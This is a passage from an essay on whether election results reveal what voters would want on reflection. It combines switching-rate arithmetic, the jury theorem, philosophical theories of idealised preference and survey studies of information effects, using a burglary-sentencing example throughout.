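A simple model shows how much error a majority can survive. Let *s* be the share of voters who vote yes in a referendum. After some improvement in their knowledge or reflection, a fraction *a* of the yes voters would switch to no, and a fraction *b* of the no voters would switch to yes. These fractions are the two sides' *switching rates*. The yes side keeps *s*(1 − *a*) of its own voters and gains (1 − *s*)*b* from the other side, so

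mature support = *s*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *s*)*b*.

If the two rates are equal, we can put *a* in place of *b*, and the formula simplifies to

mature support − ½ = (1 − 2*a*)(*s* − ½).

If the same share *a* of voters on each side is mistaken and would switch, the margin over one half is multiplied by 1 − 2*a*, so the result stays the same as long as *a* is below one half. Suppose yes wins with 52%, roughly the share that voted in 2016 for Britain to leave the European Union. If 10% of each side would switch, mature support is 51.6%. Even if 40% of each side would switch, it is 50.4%, and yes still wins.

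Small differences between the rates at which yes and no voters would switch matter much more in a close vote. If 15% of yes voters and 10% of no voters would switch, support falls from 52% to 49%. With the same rates, a 65% majority only falls to 58.75%. With 10% of no voters still switching, just over 13% of yes voters would have to switch to overturn the 52% majority, and more than 28% to overturn the 65% one. A critic who thinks voters are badly informed therefore has a much better case against a narrow result than against a landslide.

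If the same share of each side would switch, the larger side loses more voters. When 60 people in 100 vote yes and 10% of each side would switch, yes loses six voters and gains four. In the earlier example, the result stayed at 60 to 40 because ten people left each side, which was a quarter of the no voters but only a sixth of the yes voters. So knowing that both sides make mistakes isn't enough to tell whether a margin would hold, shrink or grow.

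The model also leaves out people who didn't vote. Suppose turnout is 60% and yes wins with 52% of the votes cast, or about 31 of every 100 citizens. If no voter would change sides on reflection, but the 40 who didn't vote would split 45% yes and 55% no, support among all citizens would be 49.2%. This counts against the result only if the question is what the whole population would want, rather than what the voters would want.

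We can't infer the switching rates from an election result, because any rates are compatible with 52%. The rates also depend on which improvement we mean and how long we wait. For instance, in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) found large shifts of opinion after a weekend of discussion, but these shifts had mostly disappeared ten months later.

### Random errors

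There is a good argument that random mistakes do little harm in a large electorate. In *The Rational Public* (1992), the political scientists Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro argued that even if individual opinions are badly informed and unstable, their errors tend to cancel when we add the opinions up, so collective opinion can be quite sensible.

Suppose a million people vote, and 990,000 of them choose by tossing a coin. The other 10,000 are well informed and favour one candidate by 6,000 to 4,000. The coin-tossers will split almost evenly, with a typical gap of about 1,000 votes, which is usually too small to overcome the informed voters' lead of 2,000. The candidate most informed voters prefer therefore wins about 98% of the time. This works because the electorate is large. With only 10,000 voters in the same proportions, the lead is 20 and the typical gap is about 100, so that candidate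 wins only about 58% of the time.

A similar cancellation can happen with real opinions. In the Manchester deliberative poll, many participants changed their answers on the death penalty, but the average hardly moved. The changes in each direction roughly balanced, which can happen even when people don't answer at random.

Somin thinks this is an odd way to defend democracy. If the argument worked perfectly, counting only the informed minority's ballots would give the same result. That result would serve everyone else only if they would want the same things as the minority if they were informed. Somin doubts they would, because well-informed voters differ from the rest in income, race, age, religion and ideology, among other things. In the example, 6,000 well-paid homeowners might decide the tax policy for a million people. Their informed preference is good evidence of what other well-paid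 homeowners would want, but weaker evidence of what their tenants would want.

Condorcet's *jury theorem*, published in 1785, gives a different reason to trust large groups. Suppose a group decides by majority between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter has the same probability *p* of choosing correctly, *p* is above one half, and voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Then the probability that the majority is right rises as the group grows (counting only odd group sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 1. Voters don't need to be well informed, because the result holds even if *p* is only slightly above one half.

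For example, suppose *p* is 0.6, so one voter alone is right 60% of the time. With three voters, all three are right with probability 0.6³, or 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 0.432, so the majority is right with probability 0.648. With 101 voters, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if *p* is 0.4, a majority of 101 voters is right only about 2% of the time. In a large electorate, even a small individual tendency to be right or wrong becomes a near certainty for the majority.

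Independence is a demanding assumption. A secret ballot stops people from copying each other's votes, but it doesn't make their votes statistically independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that voters read the same newspapers, use the same concepts and respond to the same events. If a widely read report misleads one voter, it probably misleads others too.

We can allow for this by letting *p* depend on the evidence that voters share. Suppose the evidence is helpful on 80% of questions, where each voter is right with probability 0.6, and misleading on the other 20%, where each is right with probability 0.4. A single voter is then right 56% of the time. If voters' errors are independent given the evidence, a huge electorate is almost always right when the evidence is helpful and almost always wrong when it is misleading, so it is right about 80% of the time. Adding more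 voters can't raise its accuracy above 80%, the share of questions on which the evidence is helpful. This version of the theorem suits politics better than Condorcet's. It gives some reason to trust majorities in general, but not on a subject about which nearly everyone has heard the same wrong thing.

### Errors that point the same way

The economist Bryan Caplan argues that voters' errors about economics do not cancel. His example in Cato Unbound's *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2006) is immigration. If some people underestimate its benefits and others overestimate them by as much, the average belief is true, and politicians can win by following the facts. But if most people underestimate the benefits, their errors add up. Caplan thinks the evidence clearly shows that the average voter's beliefs are not true. His main evidence in *The 4 Boneheaded Biases of Stupid Voters* (2007) is a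 1996 survey that compared the views of ordinary Americans with those of economists.

He finds four ways in which the public's beliefs differ from economists'. People underestimate how well markets work and the benefits of dealing with foreigners. They tend to value jobs regardless of what the work produces. They are also too ready to think the economy is bad and getting worse. In a paper also called *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, he concludes that we should "rely less on democracy and more on the market".

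Caplan also argues that such errors last because one vote changes so little that people can hold whatever political beliefs they enjoy without suffering for it. *Economics and voter irrationality*, a review of his book, objects that people who care about others do suffer, because they will be unhappy if a bad policy harms the country. That is true, but they would be just as unhappy if they had voted the other way and the policy had passed anyway. So this unhappiness gives them little reason to check their beliefs before they vote.

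Beliefs about crime fit Caplan's argument better than the cancellation argument. If people had guessed at random, about half of those with an opinion would have said that crime was rising. In Gallup's polls, the average share who said so was well above half, though crime was usually falling. But errors can also be systematic within each party and partly cancel between the parties. Since 2024, Republicans' and Democrats' beliefs about crime have moved in opposite directions, so any effects on their votes would have partly cancelled too.

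Caplan's evidence has some gaps as an argument against particular election results. A difference between the public and economists shows that the public is wrong only if the economists are right. That is reasonable to assume about the effects of a tariff, but less so about whether cheaper goods are worth the loss of a town's factory, which is partly a question of values. A shared false belief also needn't change many votes. Landry's and Shi's experiments suggest, for example, that beliefs about crime trends may have little effect on support for harsh punishment. In the switching model, even one-sided errors may leave a large majority intact.

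But shared errors can do harm even when correcting them would not change anyone's vote. If nearly everyone wrongly believes that crime is rising, both main parties may promise longer sentences. Correcting the belief might leave each party with the same voters, but both would then be free to promise something else. The switching model doesn't capture this because it keeps the options fixed. It fits a referendum on a single question better than a general election, in which parties base their manifestos on what they think voters believe.

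### When the question is one of values

The jury theorem assumes that one option is correct before anyone votes. There is a correct answer to whether doubling sentences would reduce burglary, even if nobody knows it yet, but there may be none to whether burglars deserve four years in prison rather than two. If there is no correct answer, voters have no probability of finding it, and we can't use the theorem to infer what a large majority shows.

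The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the theorem doesn't require moral facts that are independent of people. A standard that a society shared before the vote would be enough, as long as it didn't depend on the result. For example, if nearly everyone agreed that a punishment should match the harm done, people could be right or wrong about which punishment did so. If the question is unclear, voters may also interpret it differently. In a presidential election, one voter may ask who would be best for the country and another who would best satisfy the citizens' preferences, and both may answer correctly while voting for different candidates.

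Another version of the theorem gives each voter their own correct answer, such as the option that is in their own interest. On the outgrowing view, a vote could count as correct if it matches what the voter would want on reflection. Suppose 60% of a large electorate would want shorter sentences on reflection and 40% would not, and each person has an independent 80% chance of voting as they would on reflection. Then 48% of the electorate vote for shorter sentences correctly and another 8% do so by mistake. Shorter sentences still win, but with 56% of the vote instead of the 60% they would get if nobody made a mistake.

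Everyone in this example is equally likely to make a mistake, but about one in seven of those who vote for shorter sentences would switch (8 points out of 56), compared with more than one in four of those who vote against (12 out of 44). So a critic can't assume that two groups with the same chance of error would switch at the same rate.

The result changes if one group is more likely to make mistakes. Suppose 60% of the electorate would want shorter prison sentences on reflection, but a series of burglaries has made everyone angry. Only 60% of that group now vote for shorter sentences, while 90% of the other voters vote as they would on reflection. Shorter sentences then get 40% of the vote (36% from the first group and 4% from the second) and lose. This can happen even if the voters know all the relevant facts, and having more voters doesn't help because the same anger affects all of them.

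But in using these percentages, we assume that we already know what each person would want on reflection, and that it is what they want when calm. Some voters who have been burgled would dispute the second assumption. To estimate how often people vote as they would on reflection, we first have to decide which conditions of reflection count.

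## Theories of idealised preference and what they make of an election result

Philosophers have several theories of what a person would want under better conditions. They developed most of these theories to explain what is good for someone or what makes an action right, but we can also apply them to a vote. For each theory, we can ask what changes in the voter, what stays the same, and whether the actual vote is evidence of what the voter would want, raw material that needs filtering, or no guide at all.

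The burgled man can be the example throughout. He wanted longer prison sentences because he believed crime was rising, he was angry, and he thought burglars deserved four years rather than two.

### Better knowledge

The economist John Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992), also discusses informed preferences, and requires that people both have the relevant information and make full use of it. In his example, Ron has pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he doesn't know that A works better. As with Fred and the boxes, learning this would not change Ron's goal. Ron also remains the judge of what matters to him. If a drug addict decides, after carefully considering the facts, that he is better off keeping his habit, Harsanyi accepts that as his informed preference.

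An election can at best show what people prefer now. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, Harsanyi (1977) argued that people of goodwill disagree about politics mainly because they expect different consequences from the same policies. If he was right, many voters are mistaken about what the policies they support would do, and better information would settle much of their disagreement.

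The same essay gives an example of a vote that fails to show what people want even though nobody is misinformed. A thousand people strongly favour a measure and 800 oppose it. Each of the thousand will bother to vote only if he expects his vote to be decisive, which is extremely unlikely. Most of them therefore stay home, and the measure fails.

The philosopher Richard Brandt thought that having the facts might not be enough. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he describes *cognitive psychotherapy*, in which a person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moments. Brandt calls a desire rational if it would survive this process, and irrational otherwise. Nobody may use praise, shame or rewards to influence the person, because Brandt wanted only the facts to change the person's desires.

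According to Brandt, people can form irrational desires by generalising from an untypical experience. Someone bitten by a dog as a child may fear all dogs, and the fear may fade if he often thinks about how rarely dogs bite. A burgled man's wish for harsh sentences might fade in the same way if he often thought about the full range of burglaries and burglars. But if his belief about what burglars deserve survived no matter how often he did this, Brandt would have no objection to it. An election result records voters' desires, but we can't tell from it which of them would survive this kind of reflection.

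Someone who knew everything might want things for himself that would not suit the person he used to be. He would have no use for more information, for example, though the rest of us might. In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) therefore considers what the informed self would advise. He imagines A+, a version of a person, A, with complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings and a faultless ability to choose means to his ends. For Railton, what is good for A is what A+ would want himself to want if he were in A's actual position.

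Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, his imaginary adviser, would want him to want clear fluids. Lonnie's body, tastes and circumstances stay as they are, and Railton thinks these facts are what make clear fluids good for him. The adviser is just a way of working out what follows from them.

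People can also come to want what is good for them without an adviser. Lonnie happens to drink some 7-Up and feels better, and after several trips he wants clear drinks whenever he is ill. Railton therefore predicts that people will usually judge their own interests better than outsiders do, and will improve with experience. This gives votes some value as evidence of those interests. But Railton thinks such learning is less reliable when the connection between a want and its results is indirect. Lonnie feels better within hours, while a man who votes for longer prison sentences may wait years for any effect on burglary, and he won't know whether the sentences caused it.

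Railton's theory also gives political discontent some weight as evidence. He argues that a society that neglects some group's interests creates a potential for unrest, even if all its members believe it is just. His examples include movements against restrictions on voting and collective bargaining. A protest vote in a neglected town may be good evidence that something is wrong there, but poor evidence that the winning party's programme would fix it. Repression or upbringing can also keep a neglected group from protesting, so a quiet election doesn't prove that all is well.

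To judge right and wrong, rather than what is good for one person, Railton asks what would be rational if everyone affected had full information and their interests counted equally. The right sentence for burglary therefore depends partly on the interests of burglars and of children too young to vote, so even a perfectly informed majority could choose the wrong sentence.

### Wants that don't count

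In a 1977 essay, Harsanyi defines a person's *true preferences* as those he would have if he knew the relevant facts, reasoned with great care and were in a suitable state of mind for a rational choice. He also excludes antisocial preferences, such as those that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice, even though some might survive more knowledge. He argues that utilitarian ethics is based on goodwill towards everyone, so it needn't give weight to the part of a person that wishes others harm. For example, someone's mere enjoyment of a burglar's misery doesn't count in favour of a longer prison sentence.

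The burgled man is harder to classify, because his resentment could be malice or the ordinary feeling that a wrong calls for a penalty. Harsanyi offers no rule for deciding which it is. He says in a footnote that a satisfactory theory of legitimate and illegitimate interests would be a major step forward for utilitarians, but leaves the problem for another occasion.

The political theorist Robert Goodin, in *Laundering Preferences* (1986), looks for reasons that people could accept for disregarding some of their preferences. For example, if a smoker wishes he didn't want cigarettes, we can disregard his craving out of respect for his preference not to have it. Goodin also distinguishes between filtering the preferences that go into a collective decision and filtering the policies that come out, as a constitution does when it forbids some laws no matter how many people want them.

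He thought people also do some of the laundering themselves. When they decide something together, they are reluctant to defend a selfish or spiteful demand in public, so they look for reasons that others could accept. On this view, public argument has already partly filtered the preferences behind an election result. But nobody has to give a reason in a polling booth, so the burgled man could tell his neighbours that he wants safer streets and then vote out of spite.

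### Judgments that fit together

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls describes a way of improving moral judgments that he calls *reflective equilibrium*. A person starts with his considered judgments, the ones he makes confidently when he isn't upset, frightened or likely to gain from the answer. He then looks for principles that explain them. If a principle conflicts with a judgment, he revises one or the other, and continues until they fit together.

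The burgled man would have to set aside whatever he thought about sentencing while he was upset. Suppose that, once calm, he still thinks burglars deserve four years, and also that a punishment should match the harm done. He then notices that he would give only one year to a fraudster who caused far more harm. He could raise the fraudster's sentence, lower the burglar's or give up the principle, but he can't decide which from crime figures alone.

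Ballots are poor material for this process because they don't show which votes express considered judgments. But Rawls thought a majority vote could estimate which law is just if people voted for the law they thought was just rather than the one that served their interests. By that standard, a referendum on sentencing could be some evidence of which sentencing law is just, and better evidence if it weren't held a week after a notorious burglary.

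Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), sets the highest standard for the idealised person. For Smith, what someone has reason to do is what she would want herself to do if she were fully rational. A fully rational person would have no false beliefs, have all the relevant true ones, and reason well, which includes making her desires more coherent. Smith adds that all fully rational people would come to want the same things done in the same circumstances, and that if they wouldn't, there would be no reasons of this kind.

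On Smith's theory, a person's present desires are only a starting point. If the burgled man would still want four-year sentences after perfect reflection, but an equally rational person with different starting desires would not, he has no reason of Smith's kind to support them. We would learn almost nothing from a 90% vote for longer sentences unless we already thought the voters were close to fully rational. Jaffro, in *Are moral reasons response-dependent?* (2014), objects that a responsible person has to consider several moral factors together to judge something morally desirable, which is unlike seeing its colour. If so, careful people might weigh those factors differently, and we would have less reason to expect the agreement Smith needs.

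### Where the verdicts differ

If crime is falling and longer sentences won't reduce it, a well-informed voter loses one of his three reasons. The theories treat the other two very differently:

| | His anger about the burglary | His belief that burglars deserve four years |
|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi | Excluded if it is malice | Counts, unless it is malice in disguise |
| Brandt | Counts if it survives vivid thought about the facts | Counts if it survives vivid thought about the facts |
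| Railton | One fact about him that his adviser considers | Gets no special weight in deciding what is right |
| Goodin | Filtered out if he wishes he didn't feel it | Counts if he is willing to defend it in public |
| Rawls | Set aside, with the judgments it produced | Counts if it fits his principles |
| Smith | Counts only if all fully rational people would share it | Counts only if all fully rational people would share it |

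Suppose a voter's anger fades, but he still thinks burglars deserve four years in prison and has reconciled this view with his other judgments. According to Brandt and Rawls, his vote then matches what he would want. According to Railton, it might still support the wrong law. We can't say what Smith's theory implies until we know what everyone else would conclude.

The theories also disagree about a neighbour who knows all the facts and calmly enjoys the thought of burglars suffering. If her desire for them to suffer would survive cognitive psychotherapy, Brandt has to call it rational, but Harsanyi would give it no weight.

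This difference could decide an election. Suppose 52 people in 100 vote for longer prison sentences, eight of them only from settled malice, and full information would change nobody's vote. If we count every desire that would survive full information, longer sentences win by 52 to 48. If we leave out malice, they lose by 44 to 48. No voter changes sides in either count, so the switching rates in the earlier model are all zero.

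### Whether anyone could know enough

The idea of a fully informed person has a problem when the information includes what different lives are like. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls the whole approach unworkable. He gives the example of comparing all the first kisses you might have had. You would need to experience each as a first kiss, but after one you could no longer experience the others that way.

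*Against utilitarianism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sets out Sobel's argument. The idealised person might live through the possible lives in turn and remember them all, but then the earlier lives would affect how he experienced the later ones. Or he might forget each life before starting the next, but then his verdicts at different times might conflict, and he would need some way to combine them. To be fully informed about sentencing, the burgled man might have to know what it is like to serve four years in prison and to be a prisoner's child. But after four years in prison, he might not experience a burglary as he did before.

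Connie Rosati makes a related objection in a 1995 article, which Norlin (1995) reviewed. Someone who chooses between a life of sympathy for others and a life of determined insensitivity is also choosing what sort of person to be. To appreciate either life fully, she would already have to be that sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no character of her own, and so no basis for a preference.

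Norlin replies that Rosati shows that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. He also points out that her objections apply to theories that require all the information there is. They might not apply to a theory that required only what the person is capable of knowing. *Against utilitarianism* reports two more replies. Stephen Campbell argues that a ranking of lives can be accurate without being perfectly precise, and Anton Tupa argues that we can judge a life without taking the point of view of the person living it.

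These replies work fairly well for elections, because voters choose between a few policies rather than all possible lives. The burgled man could learn a lot about two-year and four-year sentences without serving either. But if we settle for less than full information, we have to decide how much is enough, and the sentence he prefers may depend on the amount we choose.

It may also depend on how he receives the information. David Velleman argued in a 1988 paper on Brandt that people can represent the same facts in different ways, with different effects on what they want, and that no single way is the ideally vivid one. The burgled man could study a table of reoffending rates, watch an interview with an elderly burglary victim, or read a letter from a prisoner's daughter. All three could be accurate and relevant but might still leave him with different preferences.

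Don Loeb (1995) was also sceptical of full information. *Against utilitarianism* summarises his argument that it could take lifetimes to learn enough, and that people's judgments might change whenever science added something new. If we counted only the science of a person's own day, what was good for him would depend on when he lived. But if we count everything that anyone will ever discover, we can hardly say now what a voter would want.

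One response is to accept that some questions have no definite answer. A commenter on the LessWrong post suggested that if some well-informed versions of a person would recommend one life and others another, perhaps neither life is better. Railton likewise allows that several options may be equally good for someone. He thinks we often know how one new belief would change a person's desires, so we might work out what A+ would want by adding up such changes. He admits that this works only if the order of the changes doesn't matter, which he calls "a big 'if'".

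### Whether the voter should care

Even a definite answer from an ideal adviser might mean little to the voter. Rosati argues that what is good for someone must connect with what she cares about. An adviser would need empathy to understand how a choice affects other people, but the person being advised may have very little of it. As Norlin explains the point, that person may be no more moved by her adviser's wishes than someone who hates chocolate would be by the wishes of an imaginary self who loves it.

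Rosati also argues that full-information theories make it hard to ask what kind of person to be, because they identify people with their current motivations. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* (1997), replies that a person's ideals are part of those motivations. This reply helps with the burgled man only if he hopes to become more forgiving, since only then does a forgiving adviser speak for something he already cares about.

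Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, asks what standard the adviser should use. A person's informed self might want leisure for himself and hard work for her, but we wouldn't conclude that hard work was good for her. We could require the adviser to be benevolent, but benevolence means wanting to promote someone's well-being, which is what the theory was meant to define. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, also doubts that Railton's theory can achieve all its aims.

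Shemmer proposes, as a minimum requirement, that an adviser give only advice the actual person could in principle reasonably accept. In one of his examples, a fully informed self converts to a religion. The information allows the conversion but doesn't require it, and the actual person could reasonably reject advice to convert. Similarly, suppose full information would turn the burgled man against all prisons, although someone else could know just as much and still support them. His conversion would then be a poor reason to call his present vote a mistake.

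### Why correct people's wants at all?

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), the philosopher David Enoch asks the more basic question of why *subjectivists*, who think something is good for a person because that person wants it, would correct people's wants at all. He compares wants to a watch. We keep its battery charged because we want it to track the time, which doesn't depend on the watch. But if its reading determined the time, a flat battery couldn't make it wrong. Subjectivists think wants determine what is good, so Enoch argues that they have no standard by which better-informed wants could be more accurate. If they correct people's wants anyway, they seem to be adjusting the theory to get answers they already believe.

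He allows that this objection may not apply to subjectivists who think our ordinary idea of value is confused and propose idealised wants as a replacement. Sobel points out that several leading subjectivists, including Brandt and Railton, offered their theories as replacements of this kind.

Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, defends correcting uninformed desires. A woman may desperately want to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. In a sense, she wants the marriage she imagines rather than the one she would get. If she were informed, her desire would be a response to the real marriage, and Sobel thinks this is reason enough for a subjectivist to prefer informed desires.

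He compares this to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The organisers might vary the order of the flavours and have her clear her palate between them, so that she finds out what each one is really like. They needn't have any view about which she ought to prefer. Similarly, a man who wants longer sentences because he thinks they will prevent burglary is imagining a law that works better than the one he would get.

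Enoch also argues that subjectivists should start from people's actual wants, because a good unconnected to a person's actual wants would be alien to that person. Sobel replies that people happily ask locals where to eat, and don't feel alienated from a good meal just because they hadn't known they would like it. Enoch continued the argument in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

Sobel's defence is convincing, but it justifies only some of the corrections that the theories make. It gives us a reason to tell the voter what four years in prison is like and what it achieves, but not to make him kinder or ignore his malice if he already fully understands the policy. Harsanyi's exclusion of antisocial preferences needs a separate moral argument. Yudkowsky's clause about being "more the people we wished we were" relies on the voter's own hopes for himself.

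### Choosing a procedure is a choice about values

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) argues that the facts don't tell us which corrections to make. He contrasts people with a robot whose program contains the goal of making paperclips. We could give the robot more knowledge and check that its goal hadn't changed. People have a tangle of desires, habits and intuitions, and the idealisation is meant to determine what their values are, so we can't test an idealisation procedure by checking whether it preserves those values.

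In one of his examples, a novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would convert him too. If he read it, he would think he had discovered a better way to live, but beforehand he might regard the change as brainwashing. We have to decide whether the altruist's idealised self should read the novel, and there is no independent truth about his values to consult.

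Carlsmith argues that the seemingly neutral standard of full information leaves too much open. It doesn't settle how to weigh simple principles against intuitions about particular cases, or whether to add empathy to the idealisation. He also asks why we should trust what people want when they are calm over what they want in a heated moment. A man angry about being burgled could ask the same about his own preferences.

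We could let each person choose the procedure for idealising their preferences, but people may be as torn about procedures as they are about policies. Some would choose one that fixed their beliefs early and never exposed them to the other side. We would need another procedure to work out what they would choose if they were wiser. Carlsmith compares appealing to that wiser choice to saying that the best voting procedure is the one that the best voting procedure would select. We also can't rely on people's approval afterwards, because brainwashing could produce that too.

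Carlsmith concludes that a person has to choose which of his possible selves to trust, and that in doing so he partly creates his values rather than discovering them. When a friend was distressed that his own idealised self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, Carlsmith answered that the friend was free to reject that self.

Carlsmith doesn't think every answer is therefore as good as any other. Different procedures may agree about a lot, and he is confident that hardly any plausible version of himself would devote its life to eating bricks. Similarly, if someone votes for the wrong candidate because two share a surname, any reasonable procedure would correct the mistake. The length of a burglary sentence is different, because the procedures disagree about which of a voter's reasons should count. Different people's idealised selves may also disagree, and *Aggregating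 Moral Preferences* (Adler 2016) discusses how one might combine their preferences.

The phrase "what people would want if they grew up" has no single meaning until someone specifies a procedure for idealising preferences. When a majority votes for longer prison sentences, for example, the phrase could mean what those voters would support if they knew the crime figures and the research on deterrence, had a year to calm down, lost the wishes they are ashamed of, or made their views on burglary consistent with their views on fraud. The majority might still prefer longer sentences under some of these procedures but not others.

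Once someone has specified a procedure, researchers can test parts of it. They can give people the relevant facts and ask them again, or wait a year and ask people who have calmed down. But surveys can't show whether the calmer answer is more mature.

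## How far more information changes political views

Learning more about politics is the part of growing up that researchers can study most easily, and they have done so in two ways. Some use surveys to estimate how people would vote if everyone knew as much as the best informed. Others give people facts in experiments and see whether their opinions change. Both groups want to know people's informed preferences, so they try to vary what people know while holding their basic values fixed.

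### The informed-electorate method

We can't observe how a badly informed person would vote if he were well informed. But a large survey usually includes well-informed people of about his age, income and religion, and researchers can use their answers to estimate what his would be. Bryan Caplan, who is a fan of this approach, describes it in a post on Econlib. It has four steps:

1. Give a large sample of people a test of political knowledge, and ask how they would vote or which policies they favour. Record their income, sex, race and other traits. The test might ask how many senators each state has, or for the names of Supreme Court justices.
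2. Fit a regression, which is a formula that predicts people's opinions from their knowledge and their traits. It can include *interactions*, which allow knowledge to affect different groups differently. For example, it might make rich people keener on markets and poor people keener on government.
3. Put the highest knowledge score into the formula for everyone, leave their other traits as they are, and predict their opinions again.
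4. Compare the new total with the actual one. The difference is the *information effect*.

Suppose a survey asks whether to double prison sentences for burglary. Homeowners make up 60% of the electorate and tenants 40%. Knowledge scores, *K*, run from 0 to 1 and average 0.5 in each group. *T* is 1 for tenants and 0 for homeowners, and the regression gives

support (%) = 75 − 30*K* − 45*T* + 50*KT*.

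For homeowners, this equals 75 − 30*K*, so their support is 60% at the average score and 45% at the highest. For tenants, it equals 30 + 20*K*, so their support is 40% at the average score and 50% at the highest.

| | Share of electorate | Support now | Support if informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeowners | 60% | 60% | 45% |
| Tenants | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| Everyone | 100% | 52% | 47% |

The proposal passes now, but would fail by six points if everyone were well informed. In the switching model, at least 9 of every 52 supporters and 4 of every 48 opponents would change sides. The real numbers could be higher because the method estimates only the net change within each group.

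The last term in the formula, 50*KT*, is the interaction, which allows knowledge to affect tenants and other voters differently. Without it, if scores varied equally in both groups, the regression would show support falling by 10 points between the lowest score and the highest for everyone, and the informed total would still be 47%. But it would show tenants' support falling from 40% to 35% as they learned more, when it would actually rise to 50%. A researcher could therefore estimate the informed total correctly and still be wrong about how information affects two-fifths of the voters.

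### Estimates for votes and policies

Larry Bartels applied the method to American presidential elections in *Uninformed votes* (1996). He used surveys from the six elections from 1972 to 1992, and measured people's knowledge by interviewers' ratings rather than a test. On average, a person's probability of voting for a candidate was about 10 percentage points away from what it would have been with full information. Most of these differences cancelled out when he added up the votes, but sitting presidents still did almost 5 points better than they would have with fully informed voters, and Democrats did almost 2 points better.

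Bartels, in *The Irrational Electorate*, later described people's actual choices as about halfway between fully informed votes and coin tosses. For instance, someone who would have a 70% chance of voting Democratic if fully informed actually has about a 60% chance. Overall election results differed from the informed results by an average of 3 points, which is enough to overturn a victory with 52% of the vote, but not one with 55%.

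Richard Lau and David Redlawsk applied a less demanding standard to votes in the same elections. As Bartels explains, they took each voter's party loyalty, policy views and opinions of the candidates' performance as given, and asked whether the voter had chosen the candidate who fitted them best. About 70% had, so around 30% chose a candidate who fitted them less well, even judged by their existing views. If such mistakes were equally common on both sides, though, correcting them would not change who won.

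Althaus (1998) studied opinions on policy in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, using questions from the 1988 and 1992 American National Election Studies. He concluded that surveys often misrepresent what the public would think if it were better informed, partly because people know little and partly because some groups know much less than others. The public looked more progressive on some issues than it would if everyone were equally well informed, and more conservative on others.

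Unequal knowledge can distort a poll even before anyone learns anything. Suppose half the tenants in the example answer "don't know" because they feel they know too little, while every homeowner gives an opinion. Out of 100 people, 80 give an opinion, and 44 of those (36 homeowners and 8 tenants) support doubling sentences. The poll would show 55% support, although it would show 52% if everyone answered.

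Caplan writes that informed opinion in this research is generally more liberal than actual opinion on social questions and more conservative on economic ones. If so, neither main American party can claim that people would support its whole programme if they knew more.

### Knowledge and the people who have it

These estimates assume that a badly informed person would, if he learned more, come to think like well-informed people who otherwise resemble him. But the well-informed people may think as they do for some other reason. Suppose half the tenants follow politics closely and score 1 on the test, and 50% of them support doubling sentences. The other half ignore politics and score 0, and 30% of them support it. The formula fits these figures exactly, so it predicts that lessons in politics would raise the second group's support to 50%. But perhaps more of the first group have been burgled,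 which both got them interested in politics and made them want longer sentences. In that case, the lessons might teach the second group a great deal without changing any of their votes.

Researchers try to separate the effect of knowledge from that of other traits by including those traits in the regression, but they can include only what the survey asked about. People who know a lot about politics may also care more about equality, or less about obedience, than others of the same age and income. If the regression leaves out these values, raising everyone's knowledge score also gives them some of the values of people who already know a lot, so the result is no longer an informed preference.

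Preferences can also lead people to acquire knowledge. Caplan points out that people who know a lot about reptiles buy more reptiles, probably because they already liked them. He thinks this is less of a problem in politics, since few people study international trade for fun. That may be true of trade, but many people follow elections for fun, and they may learn the names of senators because they already support a party.

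A person can also score well on the tests without being a good judge of policy. A reader commenting on Caplan's post thought he could probably have aced one in ninth grade, but would fear for the world if his beliefs at that age had influenced policy. Similarly, someone who can name every Supreme Court justice may have no idea whether longer sentences reduce burglary.

People who know a lot about politics may even be more likely to believe certain false things. Bartels describes a 1988 survey in which most strong Democrats said inflation had got worse under President Reagan, though it had fallen from 13.5% to 4.1%. In 1996, most Republicans said the budget deficit had grown under President Clinton, though it had shrunk from $255 billion to $22 billion. Bartels says such mistakes are often most common among people who do well on general tests of political knowledge. They pay close attention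 to politics and so hear more of what their own side would like to be true, which means that their high scores partly measure exposure to party messages.

One way to check the regression method is to see how the same people's opinions change when they learn more. *Knowledge and collective preferences* (Sturgis 2003) compared the method with deliberative polling on the same sample. With both methods, political awareness strongly affected opinion across a range of prominent policy areas. This counts against the idea that shortcuts such as party labels let people vote as if they were well informed. But it doesn't remove all the doubts about the regression, because both methods could show that knowledge matters and still give different predictions of what a particular person would come to think.

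The political scientist Robert Erikson was sceptical of Althaus's later book on the subject in a review that Caplan quotes in part on Econlib (2007). Erikson noted that the simulated, fully informed public was more in favour of free markets and more opposed to government services than the real public, but also more supportive of taxation. The poor shifted furthest to the right on redistribution, which narrowed class divisions.

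Caplan suspected that political scientists would reject the method simply because they disliked these results, but a better reason for caution is that the regression gives the same answer under two different explanations. Poor people may overestimate what government services do for them, and change their minds when they learn more. Or the few poor people who score highly may be unusual, perhaps because they went to university or work alongside richer people, and may have picked up their colleagues' opinions along with their knowledge. Informing the rest of the poor would move them to the right only if the first explanation is correct.

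### The Bush tax cuts

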